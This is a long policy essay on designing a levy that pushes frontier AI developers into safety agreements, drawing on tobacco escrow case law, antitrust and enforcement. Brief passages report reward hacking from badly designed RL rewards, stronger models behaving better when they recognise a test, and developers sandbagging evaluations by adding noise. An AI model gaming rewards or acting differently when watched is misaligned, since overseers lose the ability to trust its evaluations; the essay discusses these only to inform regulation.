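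He proposed a limit rather than a charge, but the same figure could determine which developers a levy covers. It would become outdated less easily than a compute threshold, because the score would change if a more efficient training method produced a better predictor.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own scores. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most important is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks and can make it far more capable without changing its loss. Anthropic's comparison of OpenAI models, as reported by IT之家, shows how large this problem is. The capability score is Anthropic's version of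 the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Under Pachocki's proposal, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was clearly the more capable model. A levy that applied only below 0.89 would likewise have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3. Pachocki acknowledged this weakness in his proposal. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure was "missing at least half the picture", though he still thought it highly useful.

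Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining have lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He adds that the stronger models are also better at recognising a test, so their lower scores may partly reflect better behaviour when they know they are being tested. If the trend is real, a levy on low perplexity would favour models with less pretraining, which behave worse.

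Comparing companies is difficult too. OpenAI reported its scores on its own internal code, which rivals can't use as a test. The score is also an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another's splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The total loss is 200 for both, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the second appears much worse. Dividing the total by the number of characters fixes this, provided that all the models are tested on the same text.

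A common test would have to stay secret, or developers could train on the answers. Even then, a developer could make its model look weaker than it is by submitting a version that mixes the model's predictions with 10% random noise. This multiplies the probability of nearly every correct token by 0.9 and raises the loss by about 0.1, enough to make a model with a loss of 0.76 look like one with a loss of 0.86. The developer could restore the model's full performance by removing the noise after the test. Developers could similarly understate any capability score that triggers a charge, so the regulator would have to test the version that the company actually uses. Embedded evaluators with the same access as employees could check that.

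Tests of what a finished model can do avoid Kaplan's main objection, but they are too imprecise for a levy charged per point. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a levy began at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether Google owed it for this model.

A one-point gain on a benchmark does not always represent the same gain in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can rank two models but can't show how much better one is. A small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. On the MMLU test, for example, the record rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% with GPT-4, then only to 90.2% with GPT-4.1 in 2025. According to Understanding AI, scores levelled off because about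 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. A levy per point would have almost stopped rising while models kept improving. Perplexity has the same problem near its floor, where, according to Pachocki, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

Capability is therefore a better basis for deciding who owes a levy than for deciding how much they owe. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability indexes, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI is speeding up research. A regulator could also combine them, treating a developer as covered if its model meets the threshold on any one of them.

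### How the unit decides who pays

The size of a levy depends heavily on which output is counted, as three hypothetical developers outside the agreement illustrate. The first sells 10 trillion tokens a year for $200 million. The second is a laboratory that sells little but uses its own model heavily for research. The third publishes an open-weight model and sells nothing.

| | Seller | Laboratory | Open-weight developer |
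|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold, trillion | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokens used internally, trillion | 2.5 | 20 | 0 |
| Revenue, $ million | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| Training compute, operations | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 |

Now set the rate for each unit so that the seller owes $23 million a year, the gap in the two-company example:

| Levy owed, $ million | Seller | Laboratory | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
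| $2.30 per million tokens sold | 23 | 2.3 | 0 |
| $1.84 per million tokens sold or used | 23 | 38.6 | 0 |
| 11.5% of revenue | 23 | 4.6 | 0 |
| $1.15 million per 10^24 training operations | 23 | 115 | 5.75 |

The laboratory owes fifty times as much under the training levy as under the levy on tokens sold. If its model is the dangerous one, a levy on sales does not reflect that danger. The open-weight developer owes something only under the training levy, and distillation could bring that amount close to zero.

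The revenue row also helps to judge the bills in Congress. Under Casar's 3% tax, the seller would pay $6 million, about a quarter of what it would take to make joining worthwhile. Exempting members of a safety agreement from this tax would probably attract only developers that were already close to joining.

No single measure works well for all three companies. A workable scheme could use capability tests and training compute to decide which developers are covered, charge developers with sales a percentage of revenue, and charge hosts of open-weight models based on their own sales. The levy would not cover internal use. There, a duty to give evaluators access would do more good than a charge, because a laboratory with rich investors could simply pay.

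### Setting the rate

A fixed charge per token raises low prices by a much larger percentage than high ones. A levy of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10 and 200% to a price of $0.50. The cheap tokens come mostly from small models, which are usually less dangerous. If a strong model costs $10 and a weak one $0.50, the levy raises their prices to $11 and $1.50, so the strong model costs about 7 times as much as the weak one instead of 20 times. Some customers will then switch to the strong model, which a safety levy shouldn't encourage.

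As prices fell, a fixed charge would become a larger share of the price every year. If a $10 price halved annually, a $1 levy would rise from 10% of the price in the first year to 80% in the fourth, without any decision by the legislature. The tobacco escrow rate rises automatically each year, but an AI rate might need to fall automatically.

A levy of 10% of the price is $1 on the strong model and 5 cents on the weak one, so the ratio between their prices stays at 20 to 1. The levy also rises and falls with prices. But a developer that sells below cost to win customers pays less, just when it is undercutting members most. Basing the levy on fair market value, as Casar's bill would for tokens, avoids this problem if comparable models are on sale.

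Setting the level of the rate is harder than choosing its form. The drafters of the tobacco law could match what members paid per cigarette. For members of an AI safety agreement, the burden would be mostly audits and lost time, and neither grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

Because the cost of an audit barely depends on sales, the rate per token that would match the extra cost of membership falls as a developer grows. If membership costs $23 million more than staying out, that rate is $23 per million tokens for a developer that sells 1 trillion a year, but 23 cents for one that sells 100 trillion. Any single rate overcharges the largest outsiders or undercharges the smallest. A better levy would combine a flat annual fee, about equal to the cost of the audits, with a percentage of revenue for the rest. The flat fee should apply only to developers whose models pass the capability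 test, or it would drive small companies with harmless products out of the market.

Delay is harder to price, because its cost depends on what happens to the rest of the developer's release schedule and on what competitors do in the meantime. Suppose a model would earn $30 million a month for six months, until its successor replaces it, and an agreement requires the developer to hold it back for six weeks. If the successor still arrives on its original date, the developer loses a quarter of the model's life, or $45 million. If the successor also slips by six weeks, the developer earns the full $180 million a little later, which costs it about $2 million at a discount rate of 10%. The developer may also lose customers to rivals that didn't wait, which could push the cost well over $45 million.

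Real delays are no easier to value. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next, and asked Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, but the commentary cites no amount. The share price rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock then, so the rise doesn't help much in valuing the delay.

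Earlier in the year, Anthropic held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei also said, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that the company had given up revenue for its mission at many points. Both statements are plausible, but a regulator couldn't turn them into a rate per token.

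Members also supply most of the information about their own costs, and they gain if the government believes a high figure, because their rivals will pay it. The tobacco companies could not inflate their costs this way because their payments were public. Some AI costs are easier to check than others. Anthropic calculated that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Infobae. A rival with the same total that used none for safety would have about 6.4% more computing power for improving its models. An evaluator could verify such a figure from usage records, if the agreement defined safety work narrowly enough to stop companies from relabelling ordinary research.

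A government can avoid putting a price on delay by legally requiring every developer to wait, as Amodei proposes, and using the levy only for audits and other documented costs. Otherwise it will have to find the rate by trial. It could start with a modest percentage of revenue and publish a schedule of increases that continue until companies with, say, 90% of the market have joined. Developers outside the agreement would know that they will pay more the longer they stay out, and the government wouldn't need to know anyone's true costs. The rate should also have a ceiling, because a developer that still refuses at a very high rate probably can't meet the terms, and raising the rate further would only put it out of business.

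## Keeping the scheme within competition and constitutional law

A levy with a sensible unit and rate can still fail in court. Developers that agree on limits among themselves risk breaking antitrust law, while a government that charges developers outside the agreement mostly faces constitutional objections. American judges have spent years on those objections in cases about the tobacco escrow laws, but they have only begun to consider whether AI companies may agree to slow down.

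### When competitors agree to hold back

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without considering any justification.

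A pacing agreement looks like a limit on output, because competitors promise each other not to develop or release certain products for a time. Holland & Knight distinguishes between companies agreeing to slow down and companies agreeing to fund safety research jointly while each sets its own timetable. A court would view the second kind of agreement much more favorably.

Good intentions may not protect an agreement among companies from antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. In 1978 the Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead accepts that a court might see AI differently,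 because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

The antitrust risk depends on the scheme's design. Under a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact among the companies carries the most risk. Felstead points out that firm commitments, notification, verification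 and penalties for cheating would make the pact work, but would also prove to a court that it existed.

The White House Accord carries less of this risk because its four layers of control don't limit output, which is also why it does little to slow anyone down.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his pacing essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they filed in federal court in Northern California and want to represent all paid subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's plan, and that slower progress makes a subscription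 worth less.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites an earlier statement, from July, in which senior staff at several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The staff had asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the engineers did. They don't object to a company that slows down on its own or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

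The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Companies that respond in similar ways to the same events haven't necessarily conspired, and courts have applied that principle to cigarette makers that raised prices in step after the 1998 settlement. Publicly endorsing a rival's plan to slow down is better evidence of an agreement than matching its prices, but nobody named a date, a limit or a model on September 12. The plaintiffs will also have to show that subscribers lost something because of the agreement.

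SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and take its part to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to a November 16 report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies broke the law.

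In November, by contrast, several nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing their most advanced models (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). Florida had asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. If a court granted either request, the companies would be slowing down under its order, and subscribers would have little basis for calling that a conspiracy.

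### What a waiver or a statute would change

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the Trump administration rejected the idea and that the president called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

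A waiver from federal officials would only partly protect the companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can promise not to sue, but that promise doesn't bind state attorneys general, as Felstead notes, or private customers. The subscribers could have filed their lawsuit anyway. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect joint safety work. Such guidance might persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason, but it couldn't require one to. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, also gives only partial protection.

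A statute would solve much more of the problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a set capability threshold, companies that stopped would be obeying the law, so there would be no agreement to prosecute. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

A state legislature can also shield conduct from the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court has held since 1943 that the Act does not apply to a state's own decisions, a principle known as state-action immunity. Private companies acting under a state law share the immunity only if the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises what they do, so a state can't simply pass a law that allows competitors to fix prices.

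### Star Scientific and the Constitution

The first major challenge to the escrow laws came from Star Scientific, a cigarette maker working on ways to remove cancer-causing toxins from tobacco. No state had sued the company. It estimated that joining the settlement would cost $19.8 million in 2000, so it stayed outside and in April of that year deposited $11.6 million in escrow, including $409,000 for its Virginia sales. It then sued Virginia's attorney general. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all its claims in *Star Scientific v. Beales* (Niemeyer, 2002).

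Star argued that Virginia was taking the use of its money for 25 years without due process of law. But ordinary economic legislation needs only a legitimate purpose and a rational way of pursuing it, and securing money for future judgments met that test. Star replied that the settlement showed the real aim was to neutralise the members' cost disadvantage. Niemeyer answered that one conceivable lawful purpose was enough, whatever else the legislators had in mind.

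The court applied the same lenient test to the claim that Virginia violated equal protection because it had no good reason to treat outsiders differently. Niemeyer found that the members' non-refundable payments and limits on their conduct were reason enough. He added that some of those limits might not have been enforceable if the state had imposed them by law, so a voluntary agreement can contain terms that a government couldn't order.

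Star also argued that the law interfered with interstate commerce. The Constitution stops a state from discriminating against out-of-state businesses and from regulating sales made wholly outside its borders. Star sold to distributors in other states, some of which resold the cigarettes in Virginia. But the charge applied only to cigarettes sold in Virginia, and distributors there already reported how many packs they stamped, so Niemeyer found the extra burden minimal.

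Finally, states need Congress's consent for agreements with each other that increase their power at the federal government's expense. Niemeyer thought the settlement was partly an agreement between states, because they had jointly set up the firm of economic consultants that rules on lost market share. But it didn't need consent, because it left Congress free to regulate tobacco. States that shared one auditor for AI developers could use the same reasoning.

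Niemeyer also remarked that Virginia could have taxed all cigarette makers and given a credit to those that signed. The court didn't need this point to decide the case, so it doesn't bind other courts, and he wasn't considering antitrust law. Still, the remark is an appeal court's explicit approval of a tax that spares members.

### The antitrust attack in New York

Two cigarette importers, Freedom Holdings and International Tobacco Partners, argued instead that the settlement had created a cartel and that New York's laws forced outsiders to take part in it. One of those laws stopped wholesalers from putting tax stamps on a brand unless its maker had joined the settlement or made its escrow deposits.

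In *Freedom Holdings Inc. v. Spitzer* (2004), the Second Circuit dismissed the importers' interstate commerce claim but let the antitrust claim continue. At that stage the judges had to assume the importers' allegations were true. If the escrow law cost much more than membership, it would push outsiders into an agreement that allegedly penalised companies for gaining market share. Courts call such a law a hybrid restraint because the state compels companies to take part but leaves private parties in control of competition. The judges also thought New York hadn't yet shown that it supervised cigarette prices.

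Another group of outsiders raised the commerce argument again the next year in *Grand River v. Pryor*. They pointed out that the payments and refunds depended on companies' shares of the national market, so one state's law might influence prices in the others. The Second Circuit found this plausible enough to let the claim proceed, but it rejected their equal protection claim for much the same reasons as Niemeyer.

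The New York case went to trial in November 2008, and the importers lost. Raggi (2010), in *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo*, explains why the Second Circuit upheld the result. The trial judge had compared what each group of companies paid in 2007:

| Group | Cost per carton |
|---|---|
| Original members | $5.31 |
| Later members without an exemption | $5.07 |
| Outsiders, in escrow | $5.02 |
| Early signers with an exemption, on average | $2.63 |

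The importers objected that the first figure included payments to the four states that had settled separately. Without those payments, the original members paid $4.52, or 50 cents less than outsiders deposited. But if outsiders lost 54 cents of each dollar in escrow, as estimated earlier, the $5.02 deposit cost them about $2.70, so the escrow law did not make staying out more expensive than joining.

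The market figures also counted against the importers. Outsiders' share of the market rose from 0.4% in 1997 to 8.1% in 2003, then fell to 5.4% in 2007, partly because General Tobacco joined. The importers' executives testified that they set their prices independently. Raggi concluded that the escrow law worked like a flat tax. It raised prices, but the state alone set the charge, so there was no private agreement for the Sherman Act to forbid. State-action immunity would have protected the law anyway, because New York had stated its policy clearly and fixed the payments itself.

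The importers also argued that New York lost its immunity by bargaining with the tobacco companies over the law it would pass, since the settlement reduced payments to states without such a law. Raggi rejected this too, because the Supreme Court had already ruled that a government doesn't lose its immunity by agreeing with private companies to regulate. The theory from *Grand River* failed at trial because the importers couldn't show that New York's law bound anyone outside the state.

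The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result in 2007 in *Sanders v. Brown*, which upheld California's laws as the state's own action. The court reasoned that if members were charging inflated prices, an outsider could make its deposit, undercut them and still earn a normal profit. An outsider therefore has little ground to complain about a cartel among its rivals, and Raggi held that outsiders had no standing to challenge any deal between members to divide the market.

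Raggi, however, expressly left open whether the settlement itself was lawful under antitrust law. In 2001 the Third Circuit had found that the settlement was an illegal limit on output, and it ruled for the tobacco companies only because antitrust law doesn't punish companies for petitioning the government.

Even unsuccessful lawsuits can delay a scheme. In September 2004 the trial judge stopped New York from enforcing its amendment to close the refund loophole, and the order lasted until judgment in January 2009.

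### A levy strong enough to work

The escrow law survived the antitrust challenge partly because it was too weak to force anyone to join. The trial judge found that "[n]o evident economic force" drove outsiders into the settlement. A levy like those in the earlier examples would be meant to push outsiders into joining, by charging each one more than the $23 million a year it saves by staying out. The government would probably say so in its own documents.

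This doesn't necessarily rule out a levy. A hybrid restraint requires an agreement that harms competition, so a levy that pushes developers to accept outside testing should be fairly safe. A state levy that pushes them into a private pact on how fast to train models is much riskier, because the pact might be illegal even among willing members. The state's only defense would then be immunity, which would require showing that its officials controlled the pact's limits.

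Developers could avoid much of the problem if the law exempted any company that met a public standard, whether or not it had signed an agreement with its competitors. Each developer would then deal only with the government. The scheme would lose some of the flexibility of an agreement that members can revise among themselves, but a court would find that flexibility suspicious.

### Rules that suit the companies asking for them

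Star Scientific complained that the escrow law was "naked rent-seeking legislation", meaning that it used public power to protect favoured companies. *Anticompetitive Acquiescence* (Lemley and Noti-Victor, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. It argues that companies sometimes settle cases they could win, pay for things they could use free, or request regulation they could avoid, because a costly rule can help a company if it hurts its rivals more.

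They mention that OpenAI and Facebook have publicly asked for burdensome regulation, but their main example is training data. AI companies argue in court that they may train on copyrighted works without permission, yet they also sign licences with publishers. Each licence helps show that a market for such licences exists, which weakens the legal defence for every company that relies on it. A rich company can afford the fees, but a start-up may not.

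Suppose, for illustration, that a new rule costs every developer $20 million a year, and a small rival with $100 million in sales and $15 million in profit closes. If all its customers move to one large company that keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales, the large company gains $30 million and comes out $10 million ahead after the cost of the rule. If only half of them move there, it gains $15 million and ends up $5 million worse off.

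Critics made this charge against the AI companies in 2026. The newsletter AI Central argues that the signers of the White House Accord already had all four layers of control in place. If those measures became law, the signers would have written rules they already meet, while smaller or open-weight developers would have to pay for new staff and auditors. It also reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has called the labs' safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors.

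The charge fits the Accord better than it fits pacing. The Accord places almost no burden on its signers, as one would expect if they wanted a rule mainly to burden others. A limit on the most capable models would hold back the leaders first and give smaller companies time to catch up. Amodei's plan would also subject Anthropic to evaluators whether or not its rivals accept them. The plan could still favour the leaders if the law made every developer, however small, pay for the same evaluators.

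Lemley and Noti-Victor concede that intent is hard to prove, because a company may settle for good reasons and also welcome the harm to its rivals. (Lemley represents Anthropic in copyright litigation.) Motive also has little bearing on whether a product is dangerous. Niemeyer replied to Star that its cigarettes still threatened public health, however much its competitors liked the law. Untested models could likewise be dangerous even if OpenAI profits from a rule against them.

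Antitrust law doesn't help much here, because a government may regulate at the request of companies that stand to gain. Lemley and Noti-Victor would instead have judges check whether a settlement harms outsiders, and invite those outsiders to comment, before approving it. Their example is Google's settlement with book publishers, which a judge rejected partly because it might have harmed competition. That procedure would suit a settlement like Meta's, where the payments depend on the conduct of rivals who took no part in the negotiations. For a levy, the equivalent would be a public hearing on the standards and the cost of meeting them, where small developers could object before the levy took effect.

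### State levies and federal opposition

The tobacco cases suggest that a state may charge for AI sold to its own residents, but they offer less support for a state levy on training compute. At the rate used earlier, a model trained with 10^26 operations would owe $115 million. If New York charged that amount on a model trained in Texas, and every other state did the same, the developer would owe $5.75 billion for one training run. The Supreme Court requires state taxes on interstate business to be fairly apportioned, so New York would probably have to limit its levy to its share of the developer's sales. If that share were 3%, it could charge about $3.5 million.

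The law on state rules that reach beyond the state's borders has also changed since *Star Scientific*. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law that regulates how pigs are raised if their pork is sold there, although most of the farms were in other states. A state that required safety tests for models sold to its residents could cite that ruling, as long as it treated local and outside developers alike.

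Federal opposition is a more immediate problem. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. An executive order can't cancel a state law, but Congress could override the states' AI laws, and a levy that depended on them would end too. The tobacco settlement provided for changes to its terms if Congress passed a law on tobacco, and an AI settlement should include a similar provision for federal AI legislation.

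A federal levy would avoid most of these difficulties, because Congress can tax nationwide and make exceptions to federal antitrust law.

### Private rules and foreign companies

A government must also be careful about letting members write the rules that outsiders are penalized for breaking. The tobacco states set the escrow rate in the statute itself. The refund depended on what a company would have paid as a member, but the Second and Tenth Circuits thought this link too weak to count as handing power to the tobacco companies. If an AI law exempted anyone who followed "the Accord and any standards its signers adopt", six executives could change an outsider's duties by adopting a new standard.

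Congress created a similar levy in 1935, when it taxed coal at 15% of its price and refunded nine tenths of the tax to producers that accepted an industry code. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck the law down, partly because it let the larger producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else. Congress passed a new version in 1937 that taxed producers outside the code at 19.5% but gave a government commission the final say over prices. The Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), although it recognised that the tax was mainly a penalty for staying out. For an AI levy, the safest reading of the two cases is that companies may propose standards, but a public agency has to adopt them.

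Foreign developers could raise similar objections under trade rules. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services requires a country that has opened a sector to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own. A levy at one rate for all outsiders seems to comply, unless foreign companies can't realistically join the agreement. If the agreement required evaluators approved by the National Security Agency, for example, it would in practice exempt only American companies and their close allies from the levy. China Daily, a state newspaper quoted by Tom's Hardware, called Amodei's proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Accepting equivalent tests by qualified foreign evaluators would weaken that complaint.

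Trade law has been little help to tobacco companies outside the settlement. Grand River, a Canadian cigarette maker, and its partners challenged the United States' escrow laws under the North American Free Trade Agreement, and in 2011 the arbitrators rejected all their claims. Grand River exported its cigarettes from Canada, so it had no investment in the United States for the treaty to protect, and a partner who did have one lost on the merits. A foreign developer that sells access to its model from servers at home might fail in the same way. Its government could retaliate with tariffs or a levy of its own, whatever a tribunal decided.

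## Collecting from outsiders and checking whether the scheme worked

American courts repeatedly upheld the escrow laws, but states still had to make companies comply. A cigarette maker that began selling in January 2003 owed its first deposit on April 15, 2004, so it could sell for 15 months before a state had grounds to sue. By then it might have closed. Some makers were also abroad, and a letter in the records of the Alaska Legislature (2003) acknowledges that enforcing the state's law against foreign companies was possible but hard.

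### State directories

Maine and Alaska passed the first laws to deal with this in 2001. Alaska drew up a list of companies that had broken its escrow law and declared their cigarettes contraband, which let officials seize them. But a company that closed and reopened under another name wouldn't be on the list.

Other states listed the compliant companies instead. A bill described by the Washington State Legislature (2003) required every maker to tell the attorney general which brands it sold, and allowed shops to sell only the brands in the attorney general's directory, so a new company had to qualify before its first sale. By then 33 other states had passed or were considering similar laws, because some outsiders were not making their deposits.

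In Maryland, cigarette makers must certify compliance each year by April 30, two weeks after escrow deposits fall due, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Complementary Legislation*. Members fill in part of the form and outsiders fill in all of it. If an outsider hasn't paid, the state can remove its brands from the directory, and any packs still on sale become contraband. Even the Northern Mariana Islands, a small Pacific territory, still seizes unlisted brands, according to the CNMI Office of the Attorney General's *2026 Directory of Approved Cigarettes* (2026).

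Directories work because they put the burden on wholesalers and shops, which have premises, licences and stock to lose. But a wholesaler that has bought 10,000 cartons of a brand doesn't want the state to delist it. Washington's bill let wholesalers claim refunds from the maker and recover the stamp tax from the state, according to the Washington State Legislature's summary. Without those refunds, wholesalers would have had a reason to hide the stock or lobby for the brand.

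### Bonds and importers

Removing a brand stops future sales but doesn't recover missed deposits, so some states also ask risky outsiders for a bond (a guarantee, usually from an insurer, that the state can cash). The North Carolina General Assembly set it at the greater of $50,000 or the most escrow the company has owed for a year's sales in the state. Under Louisiana's *RS 13:5078*, a maker that any state has removed from its directory must usually post at least $100,000, or the most it owed in any one state in the past five years. Removal in one state therefore makes it more expensive to start again in another.

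The minimum bonds are small. At the 2025 escrow rate of about 4.6 cents a cigarette, $50,000 covers the deposits on 54,000 packs. Louisiana also limits its losses by collecting deposits every quarter, and it can draw on the bond 15 days after a missed deposit. An outsider that sells 100 million cigarettes a year could owe $4.6 million before anyone noticed a default under yearly collection, compared with about $1.2 million under quarterly collection.

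States also made importers liable for foreign makers. Under the rule in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Joint and several liability of importers of cigarettes manufactured by nonparticipating manufacturers*, each importer owes the maker's full deposit and penalties if the maker doesn't pay, and must keep an agent in the state who can receive lawsuits. Oregon goes further. Under Public.Law's *ORS 323.806*, if an importer hasn't paid within 15 days of a demand, every cigarette it brings into the United States becomes contraband in Oregon. An importer that handles ten brands could lose its Oregon business in all of them because one maker defaulted.

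### Sales that escaped

Hawaii is close to a best case for a directory. By mid-2025 its directory listed 14 manufacturers, all members of the settlement, and outsiders had sold nothing there since 2019, according to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Report on the Tobacco Enforcement Special Fund* (2025). That year a 12-person unit made 1,690 inspections in a state with about 1,200 licensed retailers. The unit cost $1.1 million, roughly 3% of what Hawaii received from the settlement.

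Hawaii can enforce its cigarette tax more easily than most states because nearly every cigarette arrives through a port, an airport or the post. Even so, smugglers bring in American brands made for sale abroad. Counterfeit tax stamps cost as little as 3 cents, and some sellers have cut a real stamp in half to cover two packs. Officials seized 51,140 cigarettes in the year. At 16 cents of tax per cigarette, the state's tax receipts imply legal sales of about 394 million, so officials seized one cigarette for every 7,700 sold legally, but that figure doesn't show how many illegal cigarettes they missed.

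The unit also has a funding problem. Most of its money comes from cigarette taxes, which fell by 54% between 2011 and 2025, but checking a shop costs no less when it sells fewer cigarettes. Hawaii has had to top up the budget from its settlement payments.

Sales on tribal land are a bigger gap. States generally can't tax sales to tribe members on their own reservation. They may tax sales to other customers there, but they have trouble collecting because tribes are immune from most lawsuits. Arbitrators in the 2003 dispute between the states and the tobacco companies ruled that a state's duty to collect escrow covers only packs that carry its tax stamp, so a pack sold without a stamp also escapes the deposit. Alabama's *HB449* (2014) proposed counting some untaxed cigarettes.

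New York found out how large the gap could be. In 2015 it settled its dispute over enforcement by giving members a credit for outsiders' cigarettes sold on reservations to people who weren't members of the tribe. An independent investigator decides the number. The New York City Comptroller's *Up In Smoke* (2025) gives the rival figures for 2015:

| Source of the estimate | Million packs |
|---|---|
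| Consultants' forecast for the city's bondholders | 54 |
| State attorney general's office | 118 |
| Member companies | 170 to 247 |
| Independent investigator | 175 |

The city had borrowed against its settlement money based on the lowest estimate, and in December 2017 it had to draw on a reserve to pay its bondholders. The investigator later counted 165.9 million packs for 2019. Deposits by outsiders on that many packs at the 2025 rate would put about $153 million in escrow in one year. New York still uses the 2019 count for payments in 2026, although national cigarette sales fell by 29% between 2019 and 2025. A new count is expensive, and the two sides have preferred to agree on an old one.

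### Whether outsiders joined

The number of companies that have joined the settlement, now more than 40, is a weak test, because a firm with a few thousand customers counts as much as one with millions. Market shares, which NAAG publishes, are more useful. The last column is calculated from the shares and the size of the market:

| Year | Original members | Later members | Outsiders | Outsiders' sales, billion cigarettes |
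|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 93.6% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 16.9 |
| 2003 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 33.8 |
| 2010 | 83.5% | 9.9% | 6.6% | 20.1 |
| 2021 | 78.7% | 11.1% | 10.2% | 22.2 |
| 2022 | 76.5% | 13.8% | 9.8% | 19.2 |

Outsiders' share more than doubled by 2003, fell for several years and then passed its old peak. Few people had planned for this. When New York City first sold bonds backed by its settlement money in 1999, the terms required it to build up an extra reserve if outsiders passed 7% of the market. They did so within four years, which the city hadn't expected.

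Most of the fall in outsiders' market share after 2003 happened between 2004 and 2005, when their share dropped by 2.2 points and later members' share rose by 2.1. General Tobacco, which had about 2% of the market, had just joined, so its move from one group to the other could account for nearly all of that change. The directories and the closing of the refund loophole came at about the same time as the fall, which makes them look successful. An outsider did join, but the figures are little evidence of how these laws affected the others.

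The rise in outsiders' market share since 2010 is also misleading. Outsiders sold slightly fewer cigarettes in 2022 than in 2010, but their share grew because the whole market shrank by 36%. Price probably explains some of why their sales fell more slowly than members' sales. NACS's *Value Cigarettes Continue to See Growth* (2026), an interview in a convenience-store trade publication, reports that discount cigarettes took a record share of the market in early 2026 as smokers looked for cheaper packs. Some discount brands belong to members, though.

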